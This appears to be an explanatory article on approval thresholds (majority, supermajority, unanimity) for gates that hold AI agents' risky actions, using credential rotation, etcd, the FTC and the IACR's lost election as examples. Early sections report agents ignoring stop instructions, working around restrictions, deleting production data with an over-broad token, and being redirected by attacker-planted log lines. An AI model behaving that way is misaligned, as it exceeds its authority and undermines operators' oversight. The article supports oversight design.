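# Majority quorums and unanimity in multi-party approval of AI actions

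## What multi-party approval of AI actions is

Under multi-party approval, several parties decide whether an AI system may take a certain action. These parties, called approvers, may be people, institutions or other AI systems. A rule fixes in advance how many of them must approve before the system can act: one, more than half, all, or some number in between. The choice of rule affects which mistakes get through and which good actions are blocked.

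The AI systems in question are agents. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a command line, and take in the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, places approval checkpoints in the harness, the part of that software that turns the model's output into actions. A checkpoint there can stop an action regardless of the model's reasoning about it.

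### Why several approvers

Agents do not reliably stop where their instructions tell them to. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during internal evaluations. In one case, a model submitted an online form although its instructions told it to stop before submission, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The instruction to stop was only text, which the model could disregard. A gate outside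 the model would have held the form until someone approved it, provided the gate covered form submissions.

Getting approval from one human is already standard advice. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) want human approval for agent actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and TechInformed reports that their examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. The case for more than one approver comes from older practice. Schrock (2026), in the draft technical specification *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, starts from the two-person rule that governs nuclear release, large treasury transfers and changes to production credentials, under which no one, however senior, can cause the action alone. Applied to agents, the rule prevents either a hijacked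 agent or one compromised or coerced approver from causing the action alone. It does not help when enough approvers collude, and Schrock forbids anyone implementing the draft to claim that it does.

### The running example

For example, a company's AI agent maintains its live systems and proposes to replace the production credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that services use to prove their identity to databases and to each other. The agent would issue new secrets, distribute them to every service and cancel the old ones. Any service still using the old secrets would then lose access. Nobody can simply switch the old secrets back on, so a botched replacement may take hours to repair while customers wait. Five approvers decide whether the agent can proceed: the head of security, an operations engineer, the owner of the payments service, a compliance officer, and an AI reviewing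 system from another supplier.

A similar failure has happened with no approver involved. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem in a staging environment and tried to fix it without being asked. It used a token with far broader permissions than its purpose required, and a single call deleted a storage volume that held both live data and the backups. The infrastructure had no confirmation step, and the newest surviving restore point was months old.

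*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes three common ways to supervise an agent: approving actions before the agent takes them, reviewing them afterwards, and letting the agent run freely unless a risk signal triggers a halt. Reviewing afterwards suits work that someone can revert, but it comes too late if the agent has cancelled credentials.

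### One approval, step by step

The process starts with a proposal exact enough to approve. A proposal to replace credentials, for example, must include which credentials will be replaced, on which systems, in what order, and when the old ones will stop working.

The agent's proposal goes to the gate, software that controls whether the proposal is executed. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that develops such a gate, describes a design with three possible outcomes, which are permit, deny and defer (wait for human approval). *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how a gate can sort actions into such groups. One set of rules blocks whatever the company never allows, a second set lets low-risk actions through, and people review the rest. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would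 do if wrong. It also reduces the number of prompts approvers get, which matters because people who get too many start clicking approve by reflex. Replacing production credentials is hard to undo and could do serious damage, so the gate sends it to the five approvers.

The gate holds the action while the approvers consider it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one mechanism, in which the system saves a complete snapshot of the proposed call, sends out the approval requests and suspends that line of the agent's work. The agent can continue with other tasks in the meantime. When approval arrives, the system resumes from the snapshot, so it runs the call that the approvers agreed to. Without a safeguard like this, an agent could get approval to replace one set of credentials and then replace another.

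Each approver receives the proposal with evidence. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, would show them who requested the action, the rationale, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which previews what would change. In the running example, the preview lists every service due to receive a new secret, and the owner of the payments service may notice that one of its components is missing. The preview deserves more weight than the rationale because an agent's reasons can come from anything it has read, and Podala Narasimha warns that a single log line written by an attacker can redirect what an agent does. In this design, an approval covers only that one call and then expires. That seems right for credentials, because the systems may change between an approval on Monday and a call on Thursday.

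The gate counts approvals as the approvers respond. If there are enough, it executes the stored action. If so many approvers have refused that the required number can't be reached, it rejects the action, ideally passing their reasons back to the agent. If time runs out first, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether to terminate the action or hold it. Holding it gives the organisation time to escalate, for instance by calling in a deputy for an approver on leave or handing the decision to a director with the authority to make it.

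Whether the gate terminates or holds, the old credentials stay in force. The gate is fail-closed, meaning that the action does not happen if the approvals are missing, unclear or invalid. Fatmi tested a prototype against timeouts and kill switches 200 times, and it denied or deferred the action every time. These were the developer's own tests on a single machine, but they show that the behaviour is not hard to build. The prototype's automatic decision took a median of about two milliseconds, so when an action needs approval, nearly all of the delay comes from the approvers.

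### What counts as enough

N is the number of approvers entitled to decide, whether or not they respond; here N = 5. The threshold, k, is the number of approvals needed for the action to go ahead. Any set of at least k approvers is an approval quorum, or just a quorum. If k = 3, any three of the five approvers form a quorum, such as security, operations and compliance, so there are ten possible quorums of three.

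Committees use "quorum" to mean an attendance quorum, the number of members who must take part before a vote is valid, whichever way they vote. Mixing up the two meanings can change the outcome. If the five approvers work like a committee, with an attendance quorum of three and a decision by most votes cast, and three respond with two yes votes and one no, the company replaces its credentials with only two approvals. With a threshold of k = 3 approvals, the same three responses leave the action blocked.

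Abstentions also count differently in the committee and under a threshold. In the committee, an abstainer counts towards the attendance quorum but not in the vote, so two yes votes beat one no when two members abstain. Under a threshold, only approvals add to the total, so an abstention, a refusal and an unread message all leave it unchanged. They may still differ in other ways. For example, Schrock's draft preserves a refusal as a signed record, which anyone relying on the decision can weigh as evidence against the action.

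A veto is the power of a single approver to block an action. A rule can grant one to a named person (the head of security, say), but a veto can also follow from the threshold alone. To block an action, enough approvers must withhold their approval that fewer than k remain, which takes N − k + 1 of them. For the five approvers this gives:

| Threshold | Rule | Who can authorise | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
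| k = 1 | Anyone may authorise | Any one | Only all five together |
| k = 2 | Two approvals | Any two | Any four |
| k = 3 | Majority | Any three | Any three |
| k = 4 | Supermajority | Any four | Any two |
| k = 5 | Unanimity | Only all five together | Any one |

At k = 1 the action needs a single yes, which is quick, but the least careful approver can then let it through alone. The majority rule sets the threshold at floor(N/2)+1, the smallest whole number greater than half of N. A supermajority is any threshold above that and below N; with five approvers, four is the only one. At k = N, the unanimity rule, any approver can block the action by refusing or by not responding. Schrock's specification accepts any threshold from one up to the number of distinct approvers on the list, and leaves the choice to whoever writes the policy.

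### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful approval happens when an action that should have been refused goes ahead. For example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log, the agent reads it and proposes new credentials that the attacker will be able to copy, and enough approvers say yes. A wrongful block happens when an action that should have gone ahead does not. For example, a thief has the old credentials and the agent rightly proposes to replace them, but the approvals never arrive, so the thief keeps access. Computer scientists would call the first a failure of safety (something bad happened) and the second a failure of liveness (something good never happened). Failing closed guards against wrongful approvals but not wrongful blocks, and it causes wrongful blocks when approvers often don't respond.

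Raising the approval threshold reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful blocks, and lowering it does the reverse. As an invented example, suppose five approvers vote on a hundred proposals over a year, and nine proposals receive exactly three approvals. Seven of the nine are sound and two are harmful. All nine go ahead when k = 3, but raising k to 4 blocks them, which prevents two wrongful approvals and adds seven wrongful blocks. The outcomes of the other ninety-one proposals don't change. No threshold can separate the seven sound proposals from the two harmful ones, because all nine received the same number of approvals.

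Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Two sets of leaked credentials could easily do more harm than seven delays, unless one of those delays involved the thief. Huang and Zhou describe the same tension a step earlier, in the rules that sort actions before any human sees them. Rules that are too strict block safe actions and frustrate users, while rules that are too lax let dangerous actions through.

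The argument treats the verdicts as fixed, but in practice they may change with the rule. Schrock warns that adding signatories can spread responsibility so thin that no member of the group feels decisive. A higher threshold could then add less scrutiny than the arithmetic suggests. Better verdicts can reduce both errors at once. A careless yes may become a no if the preview shows that the payments service will lose access, and proof of the theft from the security team gives a hesitant approver a reason to say yes before the thief does more damage.

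## The majority formula floor(N/2)+1

Half of five, rounded down (the "floor"), is 2, and adding one gives 3, the smallest whole number above half of five.

The formula gives the smallest majority for every N, even or odd. An even N equals 2m for some whole number m. Half of N is then m, and a majority must be more than half, so the smallest majority is m + 1. An odd N equals 2m + 1. Half of N is then m + ½, so the smallest majority is again m + 1. Rounding N/2 down gives m in both cases, and adding 1 gives the majority. Equivalently, k approvals form a majority if 2k > N, which avoids division.

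The database etcd uses this formula. Other software relies on etcd for coordination, so it keeps a copy of its data on each of several servers, and a change takes effect only when enough of them agree. etcd's *FAQ* gives the required number as (n/2)+1 for n servers. It also tabulates the threshold and the number of failures tolerated for one to nine servers, and those figures match the second and third columns here:

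| Approvers (N) | Threshold (k) | Absences tolerated (N − k) | Refusals needed to block (N − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Blocking an action takes as many people as approving it when N is odd, and one fewer when N is even, because a tie leaves the action unapproved. The last column assumes that a refusal only withholds an approval. A rule can also set a separate threshold for rejection and give named approvers a veto, as *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) does for changes proposed by AI agents.

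### Two approvers, and three

With two approvers, majority and unanimity are the same rule. A majority of two is two, so each person has a veto.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers, has been in this position since November 2025. Only two of its five seats were filled when a Senate committee heard a nominee for a third on 1 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*. The FTC can act on a vote of two to none. Mondaq's *And Then There Were Two…* predicted that it would operate as usual, since both remaining commissioners belonged to the same party and seemed to agree on policy. In July 2026 they split over IonQ's $1.8 billion purchase of the chip manufacturer SkyWater. The chairman wanted to accept a settlement that put conditions on the deal, while his colleague saw too little evidence of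 harm to competition. With the vote tied, the FTC could impose nothing, and the deal closed without conditions on 1 August, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Two-Commissioner Deadlock's Impact On Antitrust Policy*.

A tied vote has the same result as no vote. In the FTC case, the merger went through. For an AI agent behind a fail-closed gate, the old credentials stay in force. But if a company lets the agent proceed unless a majority votes to stop it, the action goes ahead on a tie.

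The majority and unanimity rules first differ in a group of three, where a majority is two and unanimity is three. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an approval service for sensitive operations. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two, and it recommends a threshold below the total number of approvers. A team of three that follows this recommendation must use k = 2, the majority rule.

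### Any two majorities share a member

Any two majorities of the same N approvers have at least one member in common. Each contains more than N/2 people, so their sizes add up to more than N, which would be impossible if nobody belonged to both. More exactly, two quorums of size k share at least 2k − N members. Two three-of-five quorums therefore share at least one member, and two three-of-four quorums share at least two.

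The proof fails when k is exactly half of N. Suppose the compliance officer leaves the panel in the running example, so that N = 4, and the company sets k = 2. The head of security and the operations engineer approve a proposal to cancel the old credentials tonight. The owner of the payments service and the AI reviewer approve a rival proposal to keep them alive until Friday. Both proposals meet the threshold, and what happens to the credentials may depend on which one the gate handles first. With k = 3, both proposals could meet the threshold only if somebody approved both.

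Two conflicting proposals can both reach a majority if someone approves both. An approver may back cancellation on Monday and then, after talking to the payments team, back the delay on Tuesday. The overlap between the two majorities guarantees only that at least one person was in a position to notice the conflict. A gate can use that overlap by treating a person's approval of one proposal as withdrawing their approval of its rival.

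Overlap also matters less when a proposal has no rival. If four people vote yes or no on one action, a threshold of two can't produce a contradiction, although it lets two people act against the wishes of the other two. The overlap proof shows only that floor(N/2)+1 is the lowest threshold that prevents separate groups from authorising incompatible actions.

### A fourth approver

Going from three approvers to four raises the threshold from two approvals to three. The group can still tolerate only one absence, and two refusals still block an action.

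A fourth approver can only block an action, because going from three approvers to four raises the threshold from two to three. If two of the original three said yes, the action would have passed without a fourth approver, but now it needs a yes from either the fourth or the remaining member of the original three. If only one of the original three said yes, a yes from the fourth makes two, which is still short. Going from four approvers to five leaves the threshold at three, so the fifth can supply the missing yes for a proposal with two approvals but can't stop one that already has three.

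etcd recommends odd numbers for a related reason. With a fourth server, the cluster survives the same number of failures as before, but there are more servers that can fail. The effect is easy to calculate for people. Suppose each approver is away one day in ten, independently of the others. A group of three is then unable to muster two people on 2.8% of days, and a group of four is unable to muster three on 5.2% of days, nearly twice as many. For three out of five it is 0.9%.

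A company may still choose to have four approvers because it wants the extra strictness. Any two majorities of four share at least two people, so two contradictory proposals can't both pass unless at least two approvers sign both. But adding a fourth approver to cover for holidays makes it more likely that absences will block approval.

### Rounding mistakes

Three wrong versions of the formula turn up often. One is ceil(N/2), which rounds half of N up. Another is "50 percent plus one". The third is a comparison that accepts a share of at least 0.5 where it should demand more than 0.5. That gives the same thresholds as ceil(N/2), so one column covers both:

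| N | Majority | ceil(N/2), or "at least 0.5" | "50 percent plus one", rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (impossible) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Rounding N/2 up gives the correct majority for every odd N but falls one vote short for every even N. This error is dangerous because a developer who tests the gate with three approvers and then with five will find nothing wrong. If someone later leaves the panel of five, two approvals out of four will be enough. On a panel of two, one person can act alone, so the gate no longer enforces the two-person rule.

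"50 percent plus one" gives the right threshold for even N but is one vote too high for odd N. The *frequently asked questions* on the website of Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual on running meetings, give the example of a motion that passes by nine votes to eight. Half of 17 is 8½, and one more is 9½, so a chair who applied the phrase literally would declare the motion lost. *Muddled Meaning of "Majority"* adds the case of a committee of one, which could never adopt anything under this rule. The worst case in practice is probably N = 3, where the rule would require unanimity instead of a majority.

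The etcd expression, (n/2)+1, is correct only if the division drops the remainder. In the programming language Go, dividing the integer 5 by 2 gives 2, so the threshold is 3. In Python, 5/2 gives 2.5, so the threshold is 3.5 and the gate requires a fourth approval. Writing the test as 2 × approvals > N avoids the problem in both languages.

Part of the confusion may come from two-thirds votes, for which rounding up is correct. Two thirds of 101 is 67.33, and Robert's Rules of Order requires 68 votes, because a two-thirds vote needs *at least* two thirds, while a majority needs *more than* half. "At least" and "more than" give different thresholds only when the fraction of N is a whole number, which for one half happens at every even N.

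### A majority of what?

The correct formula is of little use if N counts the wrong people. Suppose a panel has nine members and an attendance quorum of five. Five members attend. Two vote yes, one votes no and two abstain.

| What N counts | N | Approvals needed | Result with two yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 9 | 5 | Blocked |
| Members present | 5 | 3 | Blocked |
| Votes cast | 3 | 2 | Approved |

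All three are majority rules. Abstentions can affect the result unless N is the number of votes cast, as in the ordinary majority vote of Robert's Rules of Order.

Company boards commonly use the rule in the middle row. For companies incorporated in Delaware, the state code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum* requires a majority of all directors to attend and a majority of those present to approve a decision. On a board of nine, five must attend and three can approve. The bylaws may lower the attendance quorum to a third of the directors, in which case three must attend and two can approve. Courts accept the same arithmetic for public bodies. In FTC v. Flotill Products (1967), the Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's requirement that three of the FTC's five commissioners agree before an order could bind. It held that a majority of a quorum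 may act for the whole body unless a statute provides otherwise, so two commissioners are enough when three take part.

When some members miss a vote, their votes might have changed the result. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026), a study of American public commissions, gives the example of five members, three of whom favour option A and two of whom favour option B. If both supporters of B attend but only one supporter of A does, B wins, although most members oppose it. The common law requires notice of meetings to limit this risk, so that nobody can assemble a convenient majority while the others are away.

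An approval gate collects approvals without a meeting, so the relevant comparison is with the rules for boards that act without one. Delaware Code lets a board do this only if every director consents, and a company's own documents can restrict even that. Robert's Rules of Order is stricter. It does not accept approvals collected separately as valid board approval, even if every member approves, because the members had no chance to debate the proposal together. A company that copies "three out of nine" from its boardroom into an agent's gate therefore adopts the low threshold without the debate that accompanies it at a board meeting.

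When an action needs approval to proceed, it is safer for N to include every listed approver, whether or not they respond. If N included only those who responded, a proposer could improve a proposal's chances by submitting it while likely opponents were asleep. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that approvers have 24 hours to respond and that a missing response counts as a rejection. The drawback of counting everyone is that more actions are wrongly blocked.

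### Weighted votes

Some organisations give some approvers' votes more weight. The majority rule still works if N is the total weight of all approvers and approval requires more than half of it. Under Delaware law, when a company gives some directors extra votes, every reference to a majority of directors means a majority of their votes. The overlap proof still holds because two groups with no members in common can't each have more than half the weight.

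Small changes in weight can have large effects, though. In the running example, if the head of security has three votes and the other four approvers have one each, the total is seven and approval takes four. The head of security then needs one ally, and the other four can still approve together. If the head of security has four votes, the total is eight and approval takes five. The others have only four, so the head of security has a veto. If the head of security has five, the total is nine, approval still takes five, and the head of security can approve anything alone. Because the weights are a poor guide to who has power, anyone who sets them should list which groups can approve and which can block.

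### When the list of approvers changes

Removing approvers can lower the number of approvals required. A panel of nine needs five approvals, but if four members leave and the gate recalculates the threshold, three are enough. Three allies who were too few to approve an action on the full panel can then approve it without persuading anyone else.

Bednar and Phillips describe two ways to treat vacancies on public commissions. One counts seats, so a nine-seat body always needs five members present. The other counts only members in office, so if five remain, three make an attendance quorum, and two of those three can carry a vote. American legal treatises disagree about which is the default for public bodies, but company law counts seats, which can protect shareholders. In the Applied Energetics case, the sole remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted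 himself a salary of $150,000 a year, and a Delaware court held that he could not validly do either alone.

If a quorum is a majority of all seats, vacancies can leave a body unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears employment disputes between US federal workers and their agencies, lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees. According to Bednar and Phillips, federal workers could not take their claims directly to court during that time. The FTC avoided this problem by changing its rule in 2005. It now counts only commissioners who are in office and have not recused themselves, as Kelley Drye's *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?* explains. If the FTC had still required three of its five seats, its two remaining commissioners could not have acted even when they agreed.

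As a middle course, an AI gate can count a vacancy as an absence until someone formally changes the list, and require approval for that change under the old threshold. AWS requires the team's approval for any change to its members or its threshold. A majority could still shrink the panel step by step. For example, five of nine could vote to drop the other four, and then three of the remaining five could drop two more. A minimum size, such as AWS's three approvers, limits how far the panel can shrink.

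Changes to the list of members can also break the overlap between majorities. Suppose a panel of three gains two members while part of the system still uses the old list. Two of the original members can approve one action under the old list, and the third can join the two newcomers to approve its opposite under the new one. Every old majority shares a member with every new one if the two thresholds add up to more than the number of distinct people on the two lists. Here the thresholds add up to 2 + 3 = 5 and there are five people, so overlap isn't guaranteed.

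Adding or removing one person at a time ensures that every majority of the old list shares a member with every majority of the new one. Replacing one person in a single step may not. If a new compliance officer takes over on the panel of five, each list needs three approvals, and there are six people across the two lists, so two majorities can form with no one in common. The old compliance officer, the head of security and the operations engineer are a majority of the old list, while the new compliance officer, the payments owner and the AI reviewer are a majority of the new one. Some larger changes are safe. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) points out that a group of four can shrink to any two of its members in one step, because the old majority of three and the new majority of two add up to more than the four people involved.

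The bug in that title concerns Raft, the protocol that keeps etcd's servers in agreement. An early version of Raft allowed one change to the member list at a time, so that any majority of the new list would overlap with any majority of the old one. But two different changes can start from the same list. Suppose the approvers are A, B, C and D. One administrator adds E, while another, unaware of this, removes A. A, D and E are a majority of the first new list, and B and C are a majority of the second. Each group overlaps with every majority of the original list, but the two groups have no member in common. The same pair of changes would be harmless starting from five approvers, which is another small point in favour of odd numbers. Raft's fix is to start a new change only when no earlier, unfinished change can still take effect. Another method requires a majority of both the old and the new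 list until the changeover is complete.

The order of steps in replacing an approver also matters. Suppose one of three approvers is on long leave. If the company adds a substitute first, N rises to four and the threshold to three. If the substitute's account then doesn't work, only two people can respond, and they can't remove the substitute because that takes three approvals. If the company removes the absent approver first, the threshold stays at two throughout, and the remaining two can undo a failed addition. For this reason, etcd's documentation advises removing a failed server before adding its replacement, and etcd by default rejects additions that could leave the cluster stuck.

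## How unanimity blocks legitimate actions, and what it protects

Under the unanimity rule, one missing approval stops an action, whatever the reason it is missing. When the action is legitimate, this could be called a unanimity trap, though that is not an established term. It overlaps with two familiar problems. In the hold-out problem, a project needs the consent of every owner, such as every landowner along a planned railway, so each can demand a large share of the gains. In a veto deadlock, the people with vetoes want different things and no proposal suits them all, so the existing arrangement stays in place. The unanimity trap is broader than either because it also includes cases where an approver has no objection but is unavailable, for example because they are on a plane.

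Companies can create a unanimity rule by accident when they give several people or committees separate vetoes. Until the early 1990s, any department head at IBM could block a company-wide strategy by declaring "non-concur", and the dispute then went up the hierarchy, often for months. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's advice on AI governance for the same fault. The advice called for at least seven committees or oversight structures, and if each can stop an AI project, the project needs all of them to agree.

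### Four reasons for a missing approval

Suppose a thief has a company's credentials and the company's AI agent rightly proposes to replace them, but all five approvers must agree. Four say yes. The fifth approval could be missing for any of four reasons.

An approver may be absent. Under unanimity, the company waits for the slowest of the five approvers, while under the majority rule it waits for the third fastest. If they would respond after five minutes, twenty minutes, one hour, six hours and three days, the majority rule lets the agent start after an hour, while unanimity delays it for three days and gives the thief that time to act.

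The approver may be honestly mistaken. For instance, the AI reviewing system might classify a change to every service's secrets as an attack in progress and refuse. More evidence can correct the mistake if someone learns why the system refused and can answer its objection.

The approver may be holding out for something in return. The owner of the payments service agrees that the credentials must be replaced, but refuses to approve until the company promises her two more engineers. If the replacement is worth $100,000 to the company and all five approvers try this, each asking for something worth $30,000, the demands come to $150,000 and the company is better off dropping the proposal. The approvers lose too, because they would all have preferred the replacement to nothing. Under the majority rule, a single hold-out has little bargaining power, because the company can get its third approval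 from somebody else.

Finally, the approver may be compromised. If the thief also controls the compliance officer's account, he can protect his access with a single refusal from it. Under the majority rule he would need to prevent three approvals.

The gate counts four approvals in every case, but the remedies differ. A deputy can cover for an absent approver but does nothing about a hold-out. Asking for written reasons exposes many honest mistakes and makes holding out more awkward, but a thief can also write a plausible reason. Lowering the threshold is attractive mainly because it is the only remedy that works in all four cases, but it also overrides an approver who refuses because the action really is harmful.

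### How often a sound action fails

Let p be the probability that an approver approves a sound action. If the approvers decide independently and all have the same p, the probability that at least k of N approve is a binomial sum:

P(action passes) = Σ C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over i = k, k + 1, …, N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly i of the N approve, and the sum covers every i that meets the threshold.

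Take five approvers with p = 0.9. Under the majority rule, three, four or five approvals will do:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0729
- exactly four: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.3281
- all five: 0.9⁵ = 0.5905

These add up to 0.9914, so a sound action passes 99.1% of the time. Under unanimity only the last line counts, and it passes 59.0% of the time. The gap widens as the group grows:

| Approvers (N) | Majority threshold | Passes under majority | Passes under unanimity |
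|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 99.7% | 47.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 99.9% | 38.7% |

Adding approvers helps a sound action pass under majority rule, because the extra people can make up for those who fail to approve it. Under unanimity, each added approver is one more person whose failure to approve would block the action.

Most of the sound actions that unanimity blocks are missing only one approval. With five approvers, lowering the threshold to four lets a sound action pass 91.9% of the time, which recovers about 33 of the 40 percentage points between unanimity and majority. A company that finds three of five too lax could therefore consider four of five before requiring all five.

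Better approvers also help, but unanimity among five matches the majority rule's 99.1% only if each approves sound actions about 99.8% of the time. Each would then fail to approve roughly one sound action in 580, instead of one in ten.

How far the company can close the gap in other ways depends on why approvals are missing. If half of the missing approvals are due to absences, and reliable deputies cover all of those, p rises to 0.95 and unanimity passes 77.4% of sound actions. If all of them are due to brief absences, the gate can keep the approvals it has and ask the missing people again the next day. Each approver then has two chances, so the probability of a yes rises to 0.99 and unanimity passes 95.1%. Asking again helps much less when an approver is mistaken, because they will probably make the same mistake the next day.

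The formula assumes that approvers fail independently, which is reasonable for holidays and lost phones. If they tend to fail together, as in a company-wide outage, unanimity's disadvantage shrinks. With perfectly shared failures, both rules pass a sound action 90% of the time. For hold-outs and compromised approvers, the formula probably underestimates how often unanimity blocks sound actions. A hold-out refuses because the refusal will block the action, so the rule itself makes refusals more common, and a thief targets the approver with the weakest password rather than one at random.

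### The cryptologists' lost election

In 2025, an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, failed because of the association's own unanimity rule. Members were voting to fill three director and four officer positions (IACR, 2025). They used Helios, a web-based system that encrypts each ballot in the voter's browser, adds up the encrypted votes, and then decrypts the total.

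The association gave a secret decryption key to each of the three members of its election committee, who acted as trustees. Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their part of the decryption but the third never did, according to a BBC report copied on SoylentNews. In a statement relayed by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, the association said the third trustee had irretrievably lost his private key, which it called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The encrypted ballots still existed, but without his key nobody could read the result, and the association had to cancel the election.

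The cause here, of the four, was absence. Nobody objected to the result or wanted anything in return for releasing it. The case is severe because the absence was permanent. If an approver at a software gate disappears, the company can appoint another and ask again, but no replacement could reproduce the lost key.

The association had required all three keys on purpose, so that no two trustees could collude to learn the outcome or read individual votes, according to its statement. The worry about insiders went back to its first trial of Helios. In *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010) judged that outsiders had little reason to attack such a low-stakes election, while officers had more to gain and often ran as candidates themselves. They also wanted to copy the roles of the existing postal elections, so they made every committee member a trustee. This may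 have changed the process more than they intended, because two committee members could presumably have opened the paper ballots if the third fell ill, but they couldn't decrypt the electronic result without the third key.

Helios users also could not lower the threshold by changing a setting. Carleton College's *Helios Cryptography* notes that Helios required all trustees to cooperate (k = N) and did not support decryption by a subset of them. Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) made the same point after the failure, although Bernhard, who works on voting systems, thought that other developers had already added thresholds to modified versions.

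For the new election, which ran until 20 December, the association switched to requiring two of the three keys and gave the trustees a written procedure. NDTV reported that Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost his key, resigned and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

The new threshold lets two trustees decrypt together, which the old one existed to prevent. One reader pointed this out in the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and another suggested requiring three keys out of five. That would have been a better repair, because two colluding trustees still couldn't decrypt anything and the election would survive two lost keys. Suppose, as an invented example, that each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key. Three out of three then fails in 5.9% of elections, two out of three in 0.12%, and three out of five in less than 0.01%. However, three out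 of five requires finding two more trustworthy people, and three colluders may be easier to find among five trustees than among three.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Cryptographers have known for decades how to build such thresholds. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them can be used to recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

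The simplest case uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 4, has the equation y = 7 + 4x. The pieces are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two people can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the axis at 7. One person can't work out the secret alone, because lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere.

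For a threshold of three, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to fix a parabola. For a threshold of k, Shamir uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. He does the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than both the secret and n, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime, because with ordinary numbers a piece might hint at the secret's rough size. Somebody who has k − 1 of these pieces finds exactly one polynomial for each possible secret, all equally likely, and so learns nothing about the secret.

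Before Shamir's polynomial scheme, a group would have needed something like a cabinet with many locks. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want any six of them, a majority, to be able to open the cabinet. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. No two of these groups can lack the same key, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. The cabinet therefore needs 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist carries 252 keys, compared with one number in Shamir's scheme.

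Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1 for protecting keys, where n is the number of pieces and k is the threshold, the number needed to recover the key. This is majority rule for an odd number of pieces. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the owners can still recover the key after losing two pieces, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about it. Requiring all five pieces (k = n) would protect the key even if a thief stole four, but losing one piece would make the key unrecoverable.

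He also considers groups whose members distrust one another and have conflicting interests. He writes that ideally they would cooperate by mutual consent, but that the veto this gives each member "can paralyze the activities of the group". He proposes choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. He makes this point in a two-page paper without data, but the association's election 46 years later is a fair illustration.

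A secret-sharing scheme enforces this kind of threshold mathematically, so nobody can override it the way an administrator can override a software gate, for better or worse. The scheme therefore needs spare pieces from the beginning.

### The liberum veto

The best-known unanimity rule in politics is the *liberum veto* ("free veto") of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Every measure in its parliament, the Sejm, needed the consent of all the deputies. From the mid-17th century, a single deputy's objection to one measure voided everything the Sejm had passed in that session, because its legislation counted as one whole.

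The rule became destructive gradually. Early objectors often backed down under persuasion or pressure, and in 1611 the Sejm dropped some resolutions and passed others. *Liberum veto*, on the Lithuanian history site ldkistorija.lt, credits the early veto with making majorities reconsider and take account of the provinces. In 1652 a deputy refused to let a session run past its legal time limit. In 1669 a veto broke up a Sejm before it finished its work, and in 1688 another Sejm ended before the deputies had chosen a presiding officer.

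About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto, or about one Sejm in five. The later years were worse than average. Under Augustus II (1697–1733), only 8 of 18 sessions passed any laws, and under his successor Augustus III (1733–1763), only one Sejm escaped dissolution.

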